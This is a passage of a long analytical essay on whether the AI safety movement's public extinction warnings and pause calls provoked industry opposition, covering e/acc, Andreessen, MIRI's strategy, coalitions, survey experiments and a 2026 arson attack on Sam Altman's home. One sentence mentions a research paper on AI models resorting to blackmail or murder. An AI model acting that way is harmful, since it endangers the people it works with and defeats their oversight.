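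The five parts of the backlash, from the doomer label to the turn of 2025, are not independent, so counting each as separate evidence would inflate the figure. In the example, a backlash is 1.5 times as likely if publicity was decisive. Applying that ratio to all five would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and give a probability of 88 per cent. But some of the five share a cause. Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against SB 1047, according to Transformer, and then helped to found Leading the Future. Because one opponent did both with the same motive, the two acts together are only slightly stronger evidence than either alone.

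Moving the belief much further requires evidence that is far more likely if publicity was decisive than if it was not, or the reverse. A donor's private messages might show that the pause letter persuaded them to give, or that they had planned to give before it appeared. Opposition might have surged after famous warnings but not after bills, or it might have been much weaker in places that passed similar rules without any talk of extinction. Evidence four times as likely if publicity was decisive would raise the 60 per cent to about 86, and evidence four times as likely if it was not would lower it to about 27.

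Leading the Future's public statements are weaker evidence than that. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Vlasto and his colleague Zac Moffatt told the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and that their group would be the "counterforce". This could mean that safety advocates had provoked them, but political fundraisers usually need an enemy and would probably have found one anyway. In the launch statement, the founders argue from growth, national security and competition with China, and do not discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe. That fits the view that they were defending a business, although they may have thought it unhelpful to raise the subject.

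### Timing, strength and vocabulary

A defender of the early caution about publicity can accept almost all of this. Even if opposition was certain to come, its timing, strength and vocabulary may not have been settled, and a movement can lose a great deal if its opponents arrive early, spend more or find more persuasive language.

A few more years without organised opposition would have given advocates time to work out policies and find allies in both parties. The industry would also have grown richer in those years, as Kokotajlo worried in 2020, and by 2025 companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI infrastructure. Delay helps only if advocates gain strength faster than the industry does, and their record in the quiet years is discouraging. Alexander thinks the safety movement underperformed politically for two reasons. People connected with FTX had led its early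 political work, and the company's collapse discredited it. Advocates had also concluded from the early 2010s, when their warnings inspired some people to found AI companies, that it was better to say little.

It is more persuasive to argue that the most extreme public demands could have enlarged the opposition, even if they did not create it. If crypto spent so much because regulation threatened its existence, then AI companies should fight hardest against people who want to halt their main business, as Yudkowsky did in TIME, and less against people who want safety reports. But moderate legislators also risked opposition. When Alexander looked for the super PAC's likely targets in 2025, the obvious one was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written a state safety bill, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress.

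Publicity made the clearest difference to vocabulary, since nobody could use "doomer" as an insult until the public had heard the prediction of doom. The word probably did more harm among officials than among voters. Officials heard it from Sacks, a colleague in the White House. If the AI industry copies crypto's advertisements, most voters will see attacks on a candidate's character that mention neither AI nor extinction.

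## The view that speaking out was right, and the view that it was done badly

If the industry was going to fight regulation however softly advocates spoke, their silence before 2023 gained them little. Two groups of advocates go further and blame that caution for some of the later problems. One group thinks advocates should have said plainly, and years earlier, that AI could kill everyone. The other is glad the subject became public, but thinks advocates raised it in the wrong words, through the wrong people and without allies.

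### Grace on the reasons for keeping quiet

Three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, complained of a double standard in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace described people who had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. Grace only tentatively favoured slowing AI down, and mainly objected that advocates had ruled the option out before examining it.

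One of their reasons was loyalty. Scott Alexander had warned that year against making enemies of friendly laboratories, and some advocates called any push for slower progress a "defection" against researchers who were their friends. Grace replied that those researchers do not want to destroy the world either, that many of them already think AI is dangerous, and that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. The researchers might retaliate, but advocates should then admit that they fear punishment instead of implying that speaking up would be wrong. People outside the safety community, who have no such friendships to lose, could also argue for slower progress.

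Advocates also thought the public would be too hard to convince. Grace pointed out that in surveys, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity. Grace had found strangers easy to talk to, and some, including a make-up artist and a driver in Santiago, were already worried. Grace guessed that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals close to the advocates, especially on Twitter. A few conversations are weak evidence, but if the guess is right, cautious advocates judged the public by the people least likely to agree with them.

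Grace was not afraid of clumsy regulation, because the aim was to slow AI down, and ignorant rules and public distaste slow technologies all the time. That argument does not reassure someone like Leicht, who wants precise rules for frontier models.

Alexander had also feared that restraint would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Grace answered with a simple game in which two sides each choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If either side builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything they have, which is worth ten units. If they survive, a side that built alone takes the other's ten units. Your average result is then:

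| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Your best choice is therefore to do whatever you expect your rival to do, whereas in an ordinary arms race building is the better choice whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, the game stops being an ordinary arms race once the chance of destruction passes 45 per cent, and above 90 per cent it is better to hold back even if your rival builds. The numbers are invented, and Grace notes that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If extinction meant a loss of 100 units, the first threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, which is within the range researchers gave in the surveys.

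Whether there is a race depends partly on how dangerous each side thinks AI is and on what it expects the other side to do. Advocates can influence both beliefs by speaking out, although a private briefing might influence the head of a government or laboratory just as effectively as an open letter.

### MIRI's change of strategy

For years, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) aimed its outreach mostly at people who might do technical research. In 2020 its leaders concluded that their latest research programme had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI explained that it had made policy and public communication its main priorities because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment (the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend) in time, and because the public and officials had received its warnings better than it expected. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's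 most visited page for a week. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum in 2023 by asking everyone present for their probability of doom.

The traffic and the senator's question did not amount to agreement or legislative support, but they were more than MIRI had expected, and it was hardly equipped to make use of the attention. More than a year after ChatGPT's release, the organisation best known for predicting extinction was still getting ready to speak to the public. Its newsletter had lapsed in July 2022 and did not return until MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Its communications team began 2024 with two people, according to MIRI's account of that year.

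In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy aimed at convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. As a more modest first step, it asked governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt development if they later decided to. The case for bluntness rests on the goal of a worldwide shutdown. Legislators usually bargain, and MIRI expected them to weaken an ordinary safety bill until it was useless. They would pass and enforce a worldwide halt only if they truly believed that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children, so a message that left out that claim could not bring about a halt.

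MIRI added that many people at other organisations privately agreed with it but said something weaker in public, so hardly anyone was making the full case. It accepted that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term", the loss of access that those who urged caution had feared.

The argument is much weaker for anyone who thinks smaller measures help. If a testing law would cut the risk by a tenth, a bargain that gets it passed is worth having. Even within MIRI, one staff member disagreed with the new priorities and thought the debate most lacked technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and laboratory leaders.

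### Soares on hedged warnings

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, extended the argument to people who want less drastic laws. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025), he argues that a hedged warning persuades less than a plain one. Listeners notice embarrassment, so if a speaker treats the fear of extinction as shameful, they will too. They also suspect a hidden motive when a speaker warns that everybody is about to die but asks companies only for an annual report, because the request does not fit the danger. And an official who hears only about a milder danger does not learn about the one that worries the speaker.

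Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of a statement, not its tone, and accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash. For example, according to the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a person who fears superintelligence should say that the race towards it is ridiculously risky, not merely that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make biological weapons. Another commenter, who did not share Soares's near-certainty of disaster, agreed that people should state their concerns without shame, but pointed out that a candid person may have a milder view. On this reading, Soares's advice is a criticism only of moderates who privately believe the danger is worse than they say.

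Soares's main political example is California's SB 1047. Soares had advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction and to ask for rules with real force. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill thought it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that the message had not got through. Senator Ted Cruz was saying that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance was saying that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares took these remarks to mean that both men saw an ordinary industry and an attempt at regulatory capture, and had never heard that the issue was extinction.

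Soares admits that the veto fits both readings. It also fits a third, in which Cruz and Vance would have opposed regulation however its supporters described it. Another advocate asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, given that AI companies and investors were already lobbying against a weak one. Soares recalled thinking that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. That is a reasonable trade for someone who thinks the conversation matters more than the bill, but Soares is conceding that bluntness may lose votes.

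The better evidence comes from requests for endorsements of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through loose personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, mostly responded well too. Cold emails to celebrities got few replies, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official where the other guests, urged to speak their minds, said only that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could begin within three years.

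This is good evidence that some influential people will listen to a blunt warning, but it does not show that they would have listened less to a hedged one, since nobody showed a similar group a milder book. The official at the dinner already believed in the danger, so the guests' timidity wasted an opportunity but did not lose a convert. The endorsements impressed Soares's friend, who nevertheless noted that success in 2025 does not mean the same words would have worked in 2023, since AI had improved a great deal in between.

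Much of the evidence also comes from private conversations, so it is a stronger argument against hedging than against working quietly. A cautious person could accept all of it, speak bluntly to officials in private, and still want to keep the subject out of newspapers and party politics.

### The quarrel with AI ethics

Other critics thought the public warnings of 2023 were loud enough but drove away people who might have helped. The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, disowned the letter within days. They agreed with several of its recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their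 research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that AI's harms are already here and follow from the acts of people and companies, and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

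They also distrusted the Future of Life Institute itself. In a longer extract in Axbom (2023), they describe it as longtermist, meaning that it gives great moral weight to the far future, and associate it with dreams of enhanced posthumans who colonise space. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that some critics traced longtermism to the eugenics movement.

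Later that year, *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described each side's grievances against the other. Researchers on bias and discrimination had struggled for money and attention, and companies that now invested in alignment had fired some of them for raising concerns. They then saw a rival group win governments' attention and some of its members gloat about the publicity. Safety advocates complained that critics mocked them instead of answering their arguments, and that some traced all their concerns to racism or eugenics.

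The paper finds that the main real disagreement is over how likely AI is to escape human control. It also finds that both sides blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and that neither thinks technology companies take responsibility seriously. Some ethics researchers were open to working with safety advocates if they acknowledged that talk of extinction helps AI companies, whether or not the danger is real.

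Advocates could easily have met that condition in 2023, which is the best reason to think they lost allies through their own fault. But softer words would not have won over people who think uncontrollable AI is close to impossible, because they would still regard money spent on that risk as wasted. Experiments have tested the separate question of whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

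### Jobs, power and accountability first

By 2026 some safety advocates were making much the same criticism. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, describes a survey from about two years earlier that asked 17 prominent safety experts about the community's mistakes. They mainly complained that the community was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. One of them, Richard Ngo, observed that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a group that relies on fundraising and back-room deals is sincere or merely seeking power. If he is right, quiet work helped create the suspicion that opponents later exploited.

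The alternative is to begin with what already angers people. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, calls jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres the "symptoms". McCoy sees the cause as a small group of unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power, which safety advocates have been describing from another angle. McCoy argues that the safety movement will never match the industry's money and can gain power only through allies who have voters behind them.

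An advocate on a forum for effective altruists made the same case about which harms to mention first. In a British trial from March 2026, 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The advocate compared PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London, with a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania, which gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. One reader commented that the extinction argument was wrong and that a movement focused on it could not count on their support, but that they would join one against the harms they could already see.

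Signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a protest, so the comparison is loose. The trial is stronger evidence, but only about the first step, because somebody who signs a petition about water use may never care about rules for frontier models. The advocate hopes AI regulation will develop as Britain's Online Safety Act did. That law grew out of public anger at the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, and became a broad system of regulation that ministers keep extending. The advocate admits that nobody has shown AI will follow the same path.

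An actual coalition has since appeared. In March 2026 Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced a joint declaration on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. Its supporters included faith groups, trade unions, progressive organisations and conservative media figures. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens with people being replaced as creators, carers and companions, and then in most of their jobs. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) names Steve Bannon as a backer and lists five themes: human control, concentrated power, the human experience, liberty and corporate accountability. Extinction is not among them, although the theme of human control is close to the old worry about loss of control.

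Some groups that campaign against present harms have also moved towards the safety advocates. Many on the left still regarded talk of AI catastrophe as free advertising for the companies, but Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) argued that they should not dismiss the danger. The same week, the director of a digital rights group wrote in Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that nobody should trust the industry's billionaires but that their technology is dangerous, and called for rules covering both past and future harm. In November, Schlosberg and Jones (2026) took up the cause in *It’s Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, written for Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that fights data centres.

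The hostility of 2023 was not permanent, whichever side is right about why these groups took up the subject. Supporters of a coalition can point out that the groups came to it through concern about corporate power. Supporters of candour can reply that Fight for the Future was responding to company leaders who had just called their own technology dangerous, and that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were by then also warning the public, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The AI Tipping Point*.

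### Where the two views conflict

The conflict concerns people whose real fear is extinction, since a union organiser who talks about jobs because jobs are the worry is being candid. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction was the primary concern but that advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". Soares would presumably see that as the evasion that makes listeners suspicious. Sherman says advocates who refuse the side roads are stuck.

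They have some reason to disagree, because they are thinking of different audiences. Soares's evidence comes from officials, security professionals and well-known public figures, who can act on a frightening argument once they accept it. The British trial measured ordinary adults, who may accept the same argument but see nothing they can do. Blunt warnings could therefore work better in a senator's office than at a town meeting. Organisations could then divide the work, and MIRI's strategy allowed for this. MIRI declined to invest in protests itself but was encouraged that others did.

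The demands are harder to divide up. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, while most coalition partners want protection from particular harms. PauseAI US tries to combine the two by welcoming anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reason for concern, a policy its organising director, Felix de Simone, described in Transformer's earlier article on mass movements. This guards against drift but turns away people who want safer data centres but not a pause. A former climate activist quoted in the same article expected any wider alliance to fill with passionate people who misunderstand the problem. A reader of Transformer's later article worried that a coalition built on left-wing causes would turn conservatives against AI safety.

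Supporters of candour count a law on safety reports as a failure if the officials who passed it still think of AI as an ordinary industry. They also count it as a failure if a popular movement blocks data centres while the laboratories carry on. Their own method fails if officials fully understand the warning and race anyway. Vance, by then vice-president, may be an early example. After reading AI 2027, a scenario in which AI gets out of control within a few years, he was asked whether the American government could pause in such a case. He did not know, because China might not pause too. Soares took the answer as a good sign, since Vance was at last discussing the real problem. But in Grace's game, a player who expects the rival to build should usually build too, so understanding the danger is not enough unless officials also have some reason to expect the other side to hold back.

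Supporters of a coalition see the protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 as an example of failure. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all white and mostly men. Violence may be another sign of failure. In April, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about extinction by AI. Transformer suggests that such attacks may be a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement that gives frightened people something useful to do. That is speculative, since many large movements have had violent members too.

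The coalition could also win and still disappoint some of its members. If Congress protected jobs and limited data centres but left frontier models alone, a trade union would have little reason to be dissatisfied. The safety advocates who had helped win those measures would have to start again, with fewer allies who still had unmet demands.

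## Did extinction warnings and the pause call provoke the opposition?

Both groups of advocates assume that the wording of the 2023 warnings affected how people responded. Those who defend the early caution make the stronger claim that the warnings created enemies the movement would not otherwise have had. This claim can be partly checked against dates, since the warnings cannot have created opponents who were active before they were published. Opponents also wrote about what had provoked them, although people who want to look reasonable have a motive to say the other side started it.

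### Effective accelerationism before ChatGPT

The e/acc movement predates ChatGPT by six months and the pause letter by almost ten. *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, traces the name to a few pseudonymous Twitter users who joked on 31 May 2022 that they had just invented a philosophy. One of them published a newsletter defining the idea the same day. Another, who posted as Beff Jezos, wrote on 1 June that e/acc was what happens when machine learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers.

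The founders already had safety advocates in mind. The name is a play on effective altruism, and the first newsletter reproduced a tweet addressed to worried readers that read "You cannot melt the GPUs" (the chips companies use to train AI). The line probably alludes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had suggested in a 2021 forum discussion that preventing catastrophe might take something as drastic as melting every GPU in the world. In April 2022 Yudkowsky had also told forum readers that survival was "unattainable" and that his institute would now help humanity to die with slightly more dignity.

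The early caution about publicity never ruled out posts like these, which Yudkowsky wrote for a few thousand enthusiasts on a specialist website. If those posts provoked e/acc, advocates could have prevented it only by staying silent even on their own forums.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. They argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are all products of this tendency. They also argue that central control of such a complicated system must fail, because the controllers never have enough information and their models are too simple. They conclude that when a new technology appears, it is better to let the market find uses for it than to engage in "fear-mongering".

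Only the last part of the notes replies directly to "AGI alarmists". One reply is that unconscious superintelligences need not be feared, because conscious ones would outcompete them. A footnote identifies the "anti-AGI factions" as belonging to effective altruism. But the notes mainly oppose central planning, so most of the text would make sense even if nobody had ever warned of extinction.

Later accounts disagree about what motivated accelerationism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* presents it as a corrective to years of gloom about technology in Silicon Valley, a much broader grievance than AI risk. In *Ep 76* of a podcast, the investor Joe Lonsdale said the physicist Guillaume Verdon (Beff Jezos) started e/acc to counter "the degrowth and doomer movements". Lonsdale, who later backed the super PAC Leading the Future, was speaking after "doomer" had become a familiar word. The texts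 from 2022 are better evidence, and they suggest that AI safety was one target among several.

E/acc seems to have been reaching a larger audience before the pause letter appeared on 22 March 2023. Posts from June to October 2022 that Know Your Meme collected drew about 200 likes each. One from 30 January 2023 drew 1,109, and one by the musician Grimes on 8 March drew 4,206 and about 763,000 views. These are only a handful of posts, and Grimes was already famous. ChatGPT is a more likely cause of the growth than anything advocates did.

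### How "doomer" spread

The label "doomer" is harder to date. Long before the AI debate, people applied it to those who expected society to collapse when oil ran short. An early prominent use about AI is in the title of "The AI Doomers' Playbook", an article of 14 April 2023 by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies coverage of technology. It appeared sixteen days after Yudkowsky's article in TIME. The timing fits the view that the spring warnings gave rise to the insult, or at least made critics want one.

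Advocates also had no accepted name for themselves, which made "doomer" useful as a label. On a forum that many of them used, one critic explained that "AI safety" and "AI alignment" had come to cover lesser problems as well, so Yudkowsky had tried to replace them with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which hardly anyone adopted. The critic offered to stop writing "doomer" if the movement would agree on another name. To this extent, the word simply named a group that was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme.

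Opponents soon applied the doomer label to people with other worries. By June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen was using it in an essay for his firm, a16z, to describe people who worried about misinformation and people who thought automation would destroy jobs. When Fortune (2026) covered David Sacks's warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, it described the doomer mindset as the belief that unconstrained AI will be a net negative for humanity. Many people who believe that do not particularly fear extinction. Opponents may have got the word from the extinction warnings, but they have since used it against critics whose concerns did not come from those warnings.

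In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in June 2026, Jasmine Sun, the journalist behind jasmi.news, called "doomer" the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, where it suggests somebody who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. Sun worries most about young people who avoid careful work for fear of seeming timid, because skilled researchers are scarce. Sun also said the word had been an extremely effective insult in Washington.

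This is the kind of harm that the cautious predicted, although the evidence for it is one well-placed observer's impressions. But Sun also thought that technical safety research had largely escaped the stigma, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton had raised the alarm. Hinton did so publicly, in the same spring as the pause letter. So publicity helped create the insult, but it also protected some researchers from it.

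### What Andreessen was answering

Andreessen's first essay is the best direct evidence that the warnings provoked a powerful opponent. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June, a week after the statement on extinction, Andreessen (2023) complained of a "full-blown moral panic" which people were already using to demand new restrictions and laws. The essay's links show whom he meant. They lead to New York Times stories about the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, and to Yudkowsky's article in TIME.

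Andreessen returned more than once to the most extreme passages of Yudkowsky's TIME article. He wrote that believers in "killer AI" were calling for measures up to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war", and that he would question their motives because their position was "already calling for physical violence". He compared AI risk to an apocalyptic cult and added that cults have trouble avoiding violence. Yudkowsky had called for states to enforce a treaty, not for individuals to attack anybody, but the passage was easy to present as a call for violence. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that Yudkowsky was "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and that Andreessen was treating an outlier as the norm.

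Three weeks later, Andreessen explained the timing of his essay to the technology writer Ben Thompson. He said that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, Brussels and other capitals, and that demands for regulation had reached the point where "I felt like I couldn't just let that continue" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

This counts in favour of the early caution. If publicity was decisive, one would expect opposition to appear after famous warnings and before Congress had a serious bill to consider. However, Andreessen said he acted because of the demands for laws, not all of which came from safety advocates. Shin notes that the European Union had already proposed its AI Act and that Sam Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation in May. An investor who feared regulation would have had reasons to speak up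 that summer even if Yudkowsky had never written for TIME.

Besides extinction, Andreessen's essay addresses the fears that AI will ruin society, take all the jobs, make inequality much worse and help bad people do bad things. On the first of these, he drew on what he called a front-row seat at the fights over social media moderation, and warned that the same "thought police" were coming for AI. He had formed that grievance years before ChatGPT. Without the extinction warnings, he would probably still have written against AI regulation, perhaps some months later and with content moderation as his main target.

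Andreessen (2023) states his older grievance more plainly in his next essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October. It describes a "demoralization campaign" against technology that had lasted six decades. "Existential risk" is the first of twelve names it lists for the campaign, but the others include sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and de-growth. Its longest complaint against the precautionary principle is about nuclear power. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, treats the manifesto as the successor to the June essay, but by October AI had become one example in a much larger argument.

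The manifesto also went further than the June essay. Andreessen declared that slowing AI causes deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He said he believed in accelerationism, and he put the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints". Their movement had begun as an online joke in 2022 and now had the support of one of the richest investors in Silicon Valley. The spring warnings probably contributed to that alliance by giving a pseudonymous movement and a venture capital firm the same opponent.

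### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board.

The directors had complained about Altman's honesty, not about extinction. But two of them had ties to effective altruism, and many people in Silicon Valley concluded that safety advocates had nearly destroyed the industry's most successful company. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream in the aftermath of Altman's removal and return. The episode was the second scandal to introduce effective altruism to a mass audience, after the fraud at FTX a year earlier.

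The directors had private influence over a leading laboratory, the kind of influence that people wary of publicity had hoped advocates would have, and they used it without warning the public or even most of the staff. e/acc made one of its largest gains as a result. Keeping AI risk out of the newspapers would not have prevented this, and the secrecy made it worse because the board had prepared nobody to defend its decision.

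The warnings did affect how people understood the crisis at OpenAI. After eight months of argument about doom, observers already had a story in which "doomers" fought "accelerationists" for control of the company. Without it, they might have seen an ordinary dispute between a chief executive and a board. But Altman's supporters had a strong motive to blame an unpopular philosophy, and the directors' ties to it would have come out even without the warnings.

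### What experiments can show

Experiments, unlike a timeline, can separate the effect of a message from everything else that was happening in 2023. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, is the most directly relevant to the quarrel with AI ethics. It reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Throughout, participants were much more worried about the immediate harms.

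Critics who said that talk of extinction would make the public forget present harms were probably wrong, although reading a few headlines is much weaker exposure than months of news coverage. The critics may still have been right about money and official attention, because a minister with one summit to plan or a foundation with one budget has to choose between two worries that a reader can hold at once.

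A second study is relevant to Yudkowsky's demands and the people who protest outside laboratories. A movement's more extreme members can raise or lower support for its moderates, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Participants read the same description of a moderate faction alongside a description of another faction that was either moderate or radical. Support for the moderates rose when the other faction used radical tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

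The experiments give little reason to think that Yudkowsky's article made milder advocates more popular, because its demands were radical but publishing in TIME is an ordinary tactic. Milder advocates would benefit from the comparison only if people saw two separate factions. Leicht doubted that they would, and opponents are blurring the distinction by calling everybody from street protesters to the sponsors of modest safety bills "doomers." The researchers also described the animal rights and climate movements, which were much more familiar to participants than AI safety is to most voters.

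More recent tests leave the same gap. The British trial of March 2026, in which extinction came last among several harms, measured how willing adults were to act on a message, not whether it made anyone hostile. None of these studies recruited venture capitalists, White House advisers or senior officials, the kind of people who led the backlash. A headline that slightly worries an ordinary reader may infuriate somebody with a billion dollars in AI companies. The experiments are therefore some evidence that the warnings did not turn the public against safety, but they provide almost no evidence on whether the warnings mobilised the industry.

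### Blaming doomers for public distrust

By late 2025 industry figures who had once accused the doomers of frightening Washington were blaming them for the public's dislike of AI. Sacks gave some evidence for what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Roytburg sets out. Sacks drew on Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors, among them Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. He also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

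The funding exists, but it is weak evidence of propaganda. Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to study the risk as well as to reduce it, and much of that work is technical research that few voters see. China and the United States also differ in press freedom, economic growth and trust in government, so comparing their polls cannot show what effect American donations had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the subjects the donors talk about.

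Surveys support Adelstein. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, though the group would presumably have preferred a different result. If donors' money had determined American opinion, existential risk would probably rank near the top.

When Sacks made the accusation, safety donors had done little to reach ordinary voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in 2026, reports that they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions, and that their turn to social media was a change of strategy. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got about 8,000 views for all the videos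 on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science series SciShow got 1.8 million. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley requires the established creators it supports to devote 60 per cent of their output in that time to AI's effects on society.

This gives the charge of manufactured concern more substance than it had in November 2025. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, said one of them flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, citing a detail deep in the research paper the video was about. It then reached 10 million views. Opponents could use this as an example of exaggeration for money. But the creators do not sound scripted. Hank Green, who presents SciShow, told the newspaper he leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us is silly.

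The super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump were by then calling the whole safety community "doomers". Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability, said that money on both sides had polarised the field and that policymakers now treated AI safety as something to either embrace or resist. Publicity contributed to this harm, but the industry shares responsibility for it. Sun, who interviewed many of the people now protesting against AI, thought that deep distrust of concentrated corporate power drove their anger more than technical worries did. Company leaders had told them that AI might take their jobs or kill them, but kept building it.

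### The attack on Sam Altman

The Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's house on 10 April 2026 connects the warnings to actual harm more closely than anything else in the backlash. The bomb set an exterior gate on fire at about 4 a.m., and police arrested the suspect, who had travelled from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he had struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers found kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning", in which, prosecutors allege, he admitted trying to kill Altman and listed the names and addresses of other executives and investors. These were allegations in a criminal complaint, not court findings.

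Prosecutors describe the suspect's motive as fear of extinction. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report from court documents that he wrote of "our impending extinction", and Fortune called him an "AI doomer" in the headline of their article. A blog in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Transformer, he had also posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public chat server, under a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

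PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and that violence was contrary to everything it stood for. Others in the AI world also quickly condemned it. The enthusiasm came from strangers on Reddit and Instagram, who joked about the attack and asked where they could contribute to bail, much as others had celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. Within two days police also arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, over shots fired at the same house.

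OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among the industry figures who blamed incendiary rhetoric from doomers. The charge has some plausibility. A person who believes that a company is about to kill everybody may conclude that violence against its chief executive is justified, and the suspect apparently got this belief from material that advocates had published to spread it. Some advocates had also been careless. Before the attack, the Center for AI Safety had parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when podcast clips surfaced in which he said people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the laboratories to "burn them down". Sherman later said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the work shut down.

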